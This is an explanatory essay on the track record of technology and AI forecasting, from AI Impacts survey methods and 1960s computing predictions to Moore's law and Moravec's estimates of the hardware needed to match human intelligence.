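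The response rate in 2024 was only 10%. Portfolio.hu reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results could be well off if those who didn't answer think differently about AI from those who did. For instance, people who find the whole subject silly may delete the email, which would make the median forecast too early. In 2023 AI Impacts compared the demographics of respondents with those of many people who had not responded. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as researchers in general, but demographic data can't show whether sceptics were also less likely to respond.

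The survey is also likely biased in the other direction. It draws its names from conferences where leading AI companies have become less willing to publish, so it probably underrepresents their staff, who work with the most capable unreleased systems. If, like the heads of their companies, these staff expect faster progress than academics do, a fuller sample would have given an earlier date.

A steady bias would distort the median in every survey without creating a trend. For bias to produce a drop from 45 years to 18, the mix of people answering would have to change a great deal.

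### How the wording changes the date

Small changes in the question move the answer by decades, which is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to quote a single year. AI Impacts asks a random subset of respondents about "full automation of labor" instead of HLMI. Full automation is the point at which, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. In 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098.

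These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are very unlikely to explain the gap.

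*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Adoption does usually take longer, but the question asks what machines could be built to do, not whether employers would buy them. Some respondents may have thought about deployment anyway, perhaps because the word "occupation" brings to mind employers, customers and licensing boards. According to Portfolio.hu, the researchers who ran the survey say that the reason for the gap is unclear and that differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. It's also possible that many respondents don't have a settled view and form one from whatever the question makes them picture.

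The date for full automation also moved less regularly than the one for HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, put even odds on full automation about 120 years ahead, or around 2136. By 2022 the date was 2164. It had receded by more than four years per year, while a forecast that stays twenty years away recedes by only one. A reader who had followed only this question until then would have concluded that AI was getting further away, but the date then moved 66 years earlier in two surveys.

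Survey answers also depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. Half of those asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) name the years by which it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half give its chance of existing within 10, 20 and 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the unprocessed answers from 2023. Researchers asked for years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance. Those asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. The format alone doubled the time to a 50% chance, and asking for years produced the familiar answer of twenty years.

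The question format made less difference for full automation. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 10% chance, researchers gave a median answer of 40. When asked for probabilities instead, they gave 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50.

### How the answers become one date

AI Impacts calculated the year 2047, which no respondent gave, by combining 1,714 sets of answers, each with three pairs of years and probabilities. It could not just average the years because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. In Adamczewski's data, the mean number of years until a 50% chance of full automation is 784,000, while the median is 70.

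AI Impacts instead fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing how their probability rises over time. It then averages the probabilities across all the curves for each future year. The median date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

Averaging gives a lot of weight to a confident minority. If five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the average is 38%, although three of the five consider it very unlikely. The median is 10%. For later dates, a few people who think HLMI may never arrive pull the average down instead. Under AI Impacts' method, the combined forecast for full automation reaches 50% in 2116 but does not reach 80% until 2843.

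Adamczewski used the middle probability in each year instead of the average, and merged the questions about tasks and occupations into one forecast. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can therefore support a median date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on choices that newspaper reports rarely mention. Adamczewski is moderately confident that merging the two questions is an improvement, but has very low confidence that the middle probability is better than the average. He found that the HLMI date had received far more publicity than the one for full automation, so the public has mostly heard the earlier date.

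Any single date also hides how much researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's merged forecast, a quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. He therefore recommends quoting two points on the curve, such as the years for 20% and 80%, instead of the median alone.

Wording and arithmetic can explain why one survey gives several dates, but they don't support the claim that human-level AI is always twenty years away. AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions in each survey and combined the answers in nearly the same way. For full automation, the median unprocessed answer from respondents who had to name a year was 100 years away in the 2016 survey and 70 years away in the 2023 survey.

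### The dated milestones

We won't be able to score most of these forecasts of HLMI for decades, but the surveys also ask about narrower tasks, and some of the dates forecast for those have passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gave median dates of 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing high-school essays, 2027 for driving a truck, 2031 for working in retail and 2053 for working as a surgeon.

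The translation forecast was about right. The machine only had to match an amateur fluent in both languages, and by 2024 chatbots could do that for most kinds of text in the major languages. The essay forecast was about three years too late, as GPT-4 could write a good high-school essay in 2023. A forecast of no change would have been wrong on both tasks. The mathematics forecast was also too late, since OpenAI published an AI-found solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, before the date predicted in the 2023 survey.

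AI researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about at least one physical task. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a worker in a clothes shop by the early 2020s, but no robot had managed it by then. Correcting all their forecasts for optimism by the same amount would have improved some and made others worse, as with the forecasts for chess and Go.

The survey's forecasts are hard to score in full for two reasons. First, a milestone counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. If no laboratory tries, a judge has to guess whether one would have succeeded. Second, each date is a median, so even good forecasters should see about half of their milestones arrive early and half late. The respondents' accuracy therefore depends on the whole list, and single examples such as the essays or the laundry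 tell us little about it. The 2023 list had 39 tasks, and each respondent saw four of them, which gave around 250 estimates per task.

Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 32 had also been in the 2022 survey, and AI Impacts found that the expected date had moved earlier for most of these. Few of the original dates had come due, since the surveys were only about a year apart. Respondents in 2023 evidently thought the previous year's forecasts had been too cautious, both for most of these tasks and for human-level AI in general.

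## What forecasters of the 1960s expected computers to be used for

While Herbert Simon, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky forecast what machines would be able to do, other writers of the 1960s forecast how people would use computers, which also meant predicting who would own them and where they would be kept. Such forecasts can be wrong about the form a technology takes as well as when it arrives. Several of these writers correctly expected electronic payments, home shopping and searchable libraries, but they thought giant shared computers would provide them.

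### Licklider's thinking centers

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of how he spent his working hours. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reports that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise, he once spent several hours on calculations that put the results into the same form. He then needed only a few seconds to see the answer.

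In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), J.C.R. Licklider proposed that a computer should do the searching, calculating and plotting while a person chose the questions and judged the results. Nobody could work this way with the computers of the time. In his example of how they were used, a user formulates a problem, spends the next day with a programmer, and receives a 20-foot printout the following week.

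Licklider expected people to share computers rather than own them. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so it would have to divide its time among many users, an arrangement known as time-sharing. He imagined that in 10 or 15 years a "thinking center" would combine time-shared computing with the functions of a library, and that fast communication lines would connect these centers in a network.

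Licklider's forecast was good. By 1975 researchers at dozens of American sites could use one another's computers over the ARPANET, a network funded by the Defense Department. But the forecast was partly a plan, which Licklider himself helped to carry out. In 1962 he took charge of the department's spending on computer research and used the money to support time-sharing.

His forecasts were less accurate where he assumed that costs would stay high. He wrote that storing much of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, "unless things change markedly", billions of dollars, so he concluded that computers would hold the figures and references while books held the rest. A phone with 128 gigabytes of storage now holds about a trillion bits. He also thought that a company president would use a computer only as a hobby, because business moves slowly enough for briefings, and specialists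 could operate the machine.

Licklider also reported a forecast about speech recognition. Specialists agreed that nobody could yet build a machine that recognized 2,000 words, but several organizations would gladly have agreed to develop one in five years. Two or three years earlier, the usual estimate for large vocabularies had been ten or fifteen years. It had fallen partly because researchers now hoped that programs could recognize speech without much knowledge of how speech works. Speech recognition did eventually succeed in much this way, but the researchers' hope made their forecast less accurate. In 1976 one of the best systems, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, handled only about 1,000 words.

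### The computer utility

Many people in the 1960s expected computing to become a public service. Time magazine reported that about 400 people were using an experimental time-sharing system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and that computers would become "a sort of public utility of information". Martin Greenberger, who taught management at MIT, worked out the idea in detail in *The Computers of Tomorrow* (1964). He compared computing to electricity. Both serve an enormous range of purposes, and a customer can use either without owning the machine that produces it.

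Most of the services Greenberger described now exist. He expected shoppers to insert a card in a terminal, which would check their balance and record the sale. People would shop from a catalogue at home and consult libraries from their desks. Computers would match orders on the stock exchange without the specialists who worked on its floor. Insurers would set a price for each customer instead of selling a few fixed plans. He thought personal rates would spread because the less risky half of customers would move to the insurer that offered them a better price, which would let that insurer cut its prices further.

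He thought "an on-line interactive computer service" might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964. About four in five American households had a telephone in the early 1960s, and about two in five had internet access in 2000. The forecast was somewhat early for homes, but much closer than a forecast of no change would have been.

Greenberger was much less accurate about the consequences. He thought that cashless payment would put many thieves out of work, that computers could quietly monitor themselves for fraud, and that close monitoring of credit and markets could bring the United States "within an arm's length" of a stable economy. By 2008 computers handled most credit and trading, but they did not prevent that year's financial crisis. Older forecasts had the same weakness. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what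 happened and found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself.

Greenberger expected high costs to make the computing industry either a regulated monopoly, like an electricity company, or a market dominated by one or two giant firms. Computation can't be stored, so a supplier would have to own enough equipment for the busiest hour. The programs to run the system would also be very expensive.

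### The RAND survey

Unlike Licklider and Greenberger, who each gave their own view, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, asked a group. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The method aimed to pool their knowledge without letting the most persuasive or senior person win the argument. Of about 150 people approached, 82 took part, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. They formed six panels, each of which answered four questionnaires.

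The automation panel considered 25 developments. Gordon and Helmer listed them in order of median date, so an item listed between one dated 1974 and one dated 1979 must have a median in that range. The table compares five of the forecasts with what happened.

| Development | Panel's median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Links between stores and banks to check credit and record sales | 1974 to 1979 | Electronic card checks began in the 1970s and spread through shops in the 1980s |
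| Automated searching of legal information | 1974 to 1979 | The Lexis service opened in 1973 |
| Automation of office work and services that displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974 to 1979 | Did not happen |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974 to 1979 | Common from the late 2010s |
| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | The 2020s at the earliest |

The panel did well at predicting uses that only required a computer to look up or record information, but it expected uses that required understanding language decades before they arrived. Simon and Newell had made the same mistake.

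The IQ question also shows a danger of asking experts to reconsider. In the third round, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the fourth, after Gordon and Helmer had clarified what "comprehends" meant, the range shrank to between 1984 and 2000. They presented this as a success for clearer wording, but the new range left out the years in which AI systems began to do well on such tests, which the earlier range had included. Across the survey, the spread of opinion on repeated questions typically fell by three-eighths, but closer agreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

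Some of the panel's forecasts were too slow. Gordon and Helmer included newspapers reproduced in the home by "remote facsimile" in their picture of 2100, along with household robots, but the newspapers were not in their picture of 2000. By the late 1990s, millions of people were reading newspapers on the web. Their picture of 2000 did include a universal language that had developed from automated communication.

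The 25 items did not include personal computers, electronic mail or computer games. Gordon and Helmer had warned that a survey like theirs could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs, only narrow down the dates of developments that people could already extrapolate from the present.

In RAND's more generous look back at the survey, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) counts automated translators among the many predictions that came true. The science panel's median date for them fell between 1971 and 1975, so the forecast counts as accurate only if its timing is ignored.

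### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

*The Year 2000*, the best-known forecast of the decade, covers far more than computers. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published it in 1967. It lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century, from lasers to human hibernation.

They came closer than the others to predicting the form computers eventually took. Their list includes time-shared computers that homes and businesses would pay for by use, much like Greenberger's utility. But it also includes personal pagers that might become two-way pocket phones, and home computers that would "run" the household and communicate with the outside world. Home computers did spread before 2000, though few owners used them to run the household.

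### How computers reached the home

The case for sharing a computer rested on a real economic pattern. The engineer Herbert Grosch had proposed in the early 1950s that a computer's power rises with the square of its price. Suppose $10,000 buys a machine with one unit of power. If 100 people with $10,000 each pool their money, they can buy a machine with 100 × 100 = 10,000 units, or 100 units each instead of one. Greenberger admitted that on existing machines the overhead of time-sharing could raise the cost of computing to several times this simple estimate, but sharing would still give each person far more computing power for the same money.

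The microprocessor ended this advantage. In 1971 Intel began selling a complete processor on one chip, which it had developed for a Japanese calculator maker. Factories could make such chips by the million, and small machines soon gave more computing per dollar than large ones. Licklider's reason for sharing also disappeared, since little money is wasted when a processor that costs a few dollars sits idle while its owner thinks.

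Greenberger noticed that computing was getting steadily cheaper while the price of electricity had not changed for over twenty years. He took this as good news for the computer utility. But if the price of generators had fallen as fast as the price of computing, most households would have bought their own and the electricity companies would have lost their customers. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, wrote in 1965 that cheaper circuits would lead to home computers, or at least to terminals connected to a central computer.

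The first people to buy home computers had little practical use for them, and falling costs don't explain why they wanted them. The Altair 8800, which went on sale in 1975, came as a kit with switches and lights but no keyboard or screen. Its maker hoped for a few hundred orders and got thousands within months, mostly from electronics hobbyists. Some of them started clubs, and Steve Wozniak showed the first Apple computer at one in California. He designed its successor, the 1977 Apple II, with color, sound and game paddles, partly because he wanted to play the arcade game *Breakout* on it.

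Offices had a reason to buy personal computers from 1979, when Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet. When a user changed one number in a budget, the program immediately recalculated the totals that depended on it. This removed much of the routine calculation that Licklider had complained about. Greenberger had expected managers to ask a computer "what if" questions by connecting to a simulation center as easily as dialing a telephone number. VisiCalc let them ask such questions at their own desks for about $100, plus the price of an Apple II. IBM entered the market with its own personal computer in 1981.

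Someone in 1965 could have extended the trend in computer costs and predicted that individuals would one day be able to afford a computer. It would have been much harder to predict that hobbyists and game players would support the personal computer industry until it had products to sell to accountants.

### Electronic mail and the return of shared computing

The Defense Department built the ARPANET so that researchers could use distant computers without buying their own. People who shared a machine were already leaving each other messages on it, and in 1971 the engineer Ray Tomlinson, without being asked, wrote a program that sent messages from one machine to another. Within about two years, email made up most of the network's traffic.

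In his 1960 paper, Licklider imagined the network as a way for people to reach information and computing power. He soon recognized that it would also connect people with each other. In 1968 he published an article about the computer as a communication device with Robert Taylor, who then ran the Defense Department office that Licklider had run earlier. The engineers foresaw the network well enough to build it, but they did not foresee what its users would like most about it.

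Companies sold time on shared computers throughout the 1970s, so Greenberger's utility existed for a while, but the personal computer then took most of its customers. Shared computing returned on a large scale in 2006, when Amazon began renting out computers in its data centers for as little as ten cents an hour. Customers of this "cloud" pay for what they use. Their busiest hours differ, so a supplier needs less equipment than the customers would need separately, and Greenberger's point about peak demand became a reason to rent.

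Amazon, Microsoft and Google now hold most of the cloud computing market. Greenberger had expected one or two giants, and he thought they might be big users of computers as well as manufacturers. Amazon was one such user, a retailer that had built data centers for its own shop. Unlike the utility he imagined, though, the cloud did not replace the personal computer. People reach it through laptops and phones far more powerful than any machine he could have shared in 1964.

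### The picture telephone

The telephone company AT&T overestimated how widely its Picturephone would be adopted, even though it had a working product. Visitors to the 1964 World's Fair in New York could try the device, which showed callers to each other on small screens. Commercial service began in Pittsburgh in 1970, and the company's executives expected a million sets by 1980. The service never had more than about 500 subscribers, and AT&T gave up on it during the 1970s.

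Price was one problem for the Picturephone. Its signal needed about 250 times the bandwidth of a voice call, and a customer paid $160 a month for a set and half an hour of calls, when an ordinary telephone cost a few dollars. The first subscribers also had almost nobody to call. A set is worth least to the people who buy it first, because 10 sets allow only 45 possible pairs of callers, while 1,000 allow 499,500. Many people also disliked the idea of callers seeing them at home, and a picture added little to most conversations.

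Video calls became common in the 2000s and 2010s, after people had bought computers and phones with screens, cameras and internet connections for other reasons. A video call then cost almost nothing extra, and each user could already reach many others. AT&T correctly predicted that people would make video calls, but it assumed they would pay for a separate machine and network.

Kahn and Wiener's list also included automated grocery and department stores. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay observed that such stores were technically feasible by the 1990s but that people did not want them.

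### From games to AI

Games later shaped AI in a way that none of these forecasts suggested. To draw a moving three-dimensional scene, a computer has to calculate the position and color of millions of points many times a second. These calculations are simple and mostly independent, so a chip with many small processors can do them much faster than one with a few powerful processors. In the 1990s Nvidia and its competitors began selling such graphics chips to gamers, and sales to millions of them paid for better designs.

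Training a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. This work can be split into many simple calculations that a chip can do at the same time. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that made its graphics chips much easier to program for other work. Five years later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a network called AlexNet on two graphics cards made for gamers. In a contest to name the objects in photographs, AlexNet's five guesses left out the right answer for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the next best team. Other researchers quickly switched to similar networks and chips, and today's AI companies train their systems on descendants of those graphics cards.

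A capability forecast can therefore depend on an adoption forecast. To predict in 1967 how much computing AI researchers would have in 2012, a forecaster would have needed to predict, among other things, how much people would spend on video games.

### Scoring Kahn and Wiener

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) scored Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 innovations and found that fewer than half had arrived on time. In computers and communication, about 80% had, compared with 50% or less in each of the eight other fields, which include defense, health, transportation and aerospace.

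Albright's explanation is that the capabilities of computing and communication equipment were already rising steadily in 1967 while their costs fell, so forecasters had a trend to extend. Cheaper equipment also let more people experiment with it, which kept the trend going. Kay's related point about the list is that someone who projected the mid-1960s pace of change forward would have expected too much of new materials, transport and medicine, and too little only of electronics. Fye (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from the data.

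The 80% figure is also partly due to wording. One of the four best-rated forecasts was "pervasive business use of computers", which would have come true whether businesses used desktop machines or Greenberger's utility. Kahn and Wiener got credit for predicting how much people would use computers, and rarely had to say what form the computers would take.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% did. The judges agreed about direct satellite broadcasts to homes, which were easy to verify, but disagreed about vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The futurist Andy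 Hines graded the same list alone, trying to be strict, and found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% were close.

A score of 45% would be respectable if Kahn and Wiener had said only that these innovations might happen, but they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that the innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker than 90% confidence, but the book's second list counts against that reading. It has 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would have bet at even odds, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so the 100 innovations on the first list should each have had a higher probability.

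If the forecasters gave every item a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. For computers and communication alone, where 80% came true, the same confidence would have scored 0.17. They were only slightly overconfident in that field, which had a steady trend, and far too confident elsewhere.

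### The science-fiction writers

Kahn and Wiener were professionals with a staff. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful amateurs had done, because critics of his views on AI often claim that nobody can predict the distant future. He commissioned a study of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. Because they were famous for entertaining stories, he hoped he was not selecting them for their accurate predictions.

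Arb Research, a small consultancy, collected about a third of the three men's nonfiction, ignored the fiction, and marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) says the results "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The percentages below exclude ambiguous predictions. The last column covers predictions about how technology would affect the economy and culture, and is the total minus the predictions about pure technology.

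| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right | Technology only | Economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |

(Karnofsky's text rounds these to about half for Asimov and "closer to 35%" for Heinlein.)

All three were better at predicting what technology would be able to do than what people would do with it. This fits the history of the Picturephone and Wise's finding about earlier forecasts. But the samples are small, especially for Asimov, whose 73% comes from 15 predictions.

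### Karnofsky and Luu

Karnofsky concludes that the record is fine. Asimov got nearly half of his predictions right, and many of them were detailed and not obvious. The three men wrote casually, gave few reasons and stated no probabilities, whereas people who forecast AI today survey experts, write long reports and practice estimating probabilities. Karnofsky argues that even if this effort adds nothing, a record like Asimov's is good enough to justify taking the possibility of transformative AI seriously. He agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but says this doesn't mean they had nothing useful to say.

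The programmer Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion after examining predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon's at 10%. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, made predictions that were mostly too vague to score. Luu found that poor predictors applied one or two big ideas, such as endless exponential growth, to subjects they knew superficially, and seldom examined their past mistakes.

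Luu contrasts them with people who knew their field deeply, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, whom he scores at 50%. He chose these better predictors from memory and admits that this may have biased the comparison. Yegge's score is close to Asimov's, so Luu and Karnofsky seem to agree roughly on what a good record looks like, though they disagree about how common such records are.

Much of the gap may come from grading. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy, but when Luu checked a list that a supporter had cited as evidence, he got 7%. A difference that large has to come from how willing graders are to read vague sentences in the forecaster's favor or forgive late dates, rather than from differences in the predictions themselves.

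Arb's grading involved similar choices. In 1949, Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide "electronic brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first graded this as correct, apparently because autopilots exist, then changed the grade to ambiguous after a reader objected. Heinlein also wrote of interplanetary travel, "It's yours when you pay for it." Arb read this as a promise of commercial flights and marked it wrong. The same reader took it to mean that the technology would be ready whenever someone funded it, which would be much closer to the truth.

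Asimov's score also depends on how ambiguous predictions are counted. It is 44% if his 14 ambiguous predictions are left out, 35% if they count as wrong, and 56% if they count as right. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model grade one of Asimov's articles by Arb's rules. The model and Arb's graders gave the same mark to seven of the ten predictions they had both identified, and the model was generally harsher. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's marks closer to Arb's, so independent graders might well agree less often.

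The choice of forecasters also matters. Karnofsky did not pick the Big Three for their accuracy, but science fiction may stay famous partly because its picture of the future has aged well. If so, these writers are better forecasters than a typical thoughtful amateur. Professional futurists could be worse than typical, since bold claims sell books and lectures. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the forecasters and how much from the grading would require grading both groups by the same rules.

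Even a percentage scored strictly and consistently would mean little without a measure of how difficult the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mainly because Caplan makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's bad ones. Some of Heinlein's few successes were predictions that things like time travel would not happen. Arb tried to account for this by rating difficulty from 1 to 5. On the hardest predictions, Asimov still got 48% right, while Heinlein got 1 out of 17.

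But Arb's graders assigned those ratings decades later, when they already knew which ideas had worked. Karnofsky, for example, is impressed that Asimov predicted in 1964 that telephone screens would show callers to each other and display documents and books. Asimov made this prediction in an essay about the World's Fair, where visitors could already try part of what he described, because AT&T was demonstrating the Picturephone there. A better test would compare each prediction with the odds that informed people gave it at the time, but Muehlhauser found no such poll for Kahn and Wiener's list.

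## From Moore's law to forecasts based on computing power

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made their most accurate forecasts in computing and communication, where costs were already falling steadily. Since then, forecasters have based the most detailed predictions of AI on that trend. These predictions combine the claim that the amount of computing people can afford will keep growing at roughly its past rate with the claim that a machine will match human abilities once its makers can use a certain amount of computing. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the second, so a forecast can be right about hardware and still be decades off about when a machine will match human abilities.

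### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore headed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one chip. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that he drew a line through five points for the years 1959 to 1964. Each point showed how many components a chip should have for each component to be cheapest. That number was doubling every year, and ten more years of doubling would take it from about 64 to about 65,000 by 1975.

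Moore was confident that the trend would continue in the short term. He called the longer term "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason why the rate should change for at least ten years, according to the passage reprinted in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*. His argument was partly economic. Packing more components onto a chip made each one cheaper, so manufacturers would have a reason to do it, according to the summary above his article, reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

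The forecast was very good. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the ten years, so Moore was about one year too early, while a forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of about 500. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, and chipmakers have roughly kept to that pace since. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI, had 80 billion in 2022, which is a doubling about every two years. Chipmakers also used the law as a target in planning their research, so Moore's forecast, like J. C. R. Licklider's forecast of computer networks, partly caused its own success.

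Predictions that the trend was about to end have been frequent and mostly too early. Engineers long doubted that factories could print details much smaller than the wavelength of the light they used, but by the 2010s factories were using 193-nanometre light to print details a fraction of that size. Moore himself titled a 2003 paper "No Exponential Is Forever" and added in the subtitle that "forever" could be delayed.

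Some of these people were right about processor speed. "Moore's law" often refers loosely to the speed and price of computers as well as the number of components on a chip. Clock speeds had risen for decades but levelled off at around 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s because faster chips overheated, so someone who predicted in 2003 that Moore's law would soon end was right about clock speed, though wrong about transistors. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip. This did little for programs that must work one step at a time, but it suited graphics and neural networks, so AI researchers lost less than most computer users when clock speeds stalled.

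### Do other technologies follow such curves?

Moore's law may be famous only because it is the one extrapolation that happened to work. To find out, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory, solar panels and beer. They then used a method called hindcasting, in which they chose a past year for each technology, fitted a formula only to data from before that year, and compared its forecasts with what happened next.

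Nagy and colleagues tested a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost of something falls by a constant percentage each year, against several rivals. The best known is Wright's law, proposed by the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright in 1936, which holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Many other technologies also improved exponentially, but more slowly than computers. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that they dropped it.

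The two laws perform alike because production also tends to grow exponentially. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, and production doubles every two years. The cost then falls by 20% every two years, and no one can tell from the data whether time or production is responsible. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond et al., 2017) later tested both laws and found that their forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

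The difference would matter if investors lost interest in AI and chip production stopped growing. Computing would keep getting cheaper at the same rate under Moore's law, but much more slowly under Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues had few cases in which annual production fell significantly, so their data can't show which would happen.

### How fast the error grows

A forecaster also needs to know how far from the curve the future is likely to fall. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a "random walk with drift". Each year the cost changes by its usual percentage plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from wherever the shock left it:

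y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is the shock, which has a standard deviation of K. If a shortage raises prices this year, the model has no tendency to return to the old trend line, so errors accumulate.

Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead. The expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is

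K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the last bracket comes from the shocks that accumulate over the forecast horizon. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope, which affects the forecast more with every year ahead and less with more data. The fraction in the middle accounts for uncertainty about K and is close to 1 when m is large.

Farmer and Lafond, for example, had 38 years of transistor prices, and so 37 yearly changes, with μ = −0.50 and K = 0.24. The central forecast for ten years ahead is that the logarithm of the price falls by 5.0, so the price falls by a factor of e^5, or about 148. The last bracket is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7. Multiplying by 36/34 and by 0.24² gives an expected squared error of 0.77, whose square root is 0.88. Since e^0.88 is 2.4, a typical miss is a factor of 2.4 in either direction, so the price would probably fall by a factor of between 60 and 360.

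The formula makes forecasts look a little more certain than they are. When Farmer and Lafond made thousands of forecasts from past data, the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Their correction for this raises the typical error in the example to a factor of 3.3.

Transistor prices fell so quickly that an error of a factor of 3.3 is only about 2.4 years of progress. Solar panels became cheaper by about 10% a year, and the same corrected calculation gives a typical ten-year error of a factor of 2.1. This is a smaller error in price, but it amounts to more than seven years of progress. When prices fall quickly, a forecaster can be badly wrong about the price in a given year and still be nearly right about when the price will reach a given level.

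These tests also made forecasting look somewhat easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole period. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones those would be. One of the 13 they dropped was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than the curve predicted. Even so, extrapolation compares well with at least some expert opinion. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were about a third of the actual cost.

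### Moravec's step from hardware to intelligence

None of these curves measures intelligence. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who began this work as a student at Stanford University, connected computing power to intelligence by comparing computers with nervous systems. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations a second, such as finding edges, on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, then the standard computer for AI research, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He thought engineers could close a millionfold gap in ten years, and that machines might equal humans "perhaps by the next decade".

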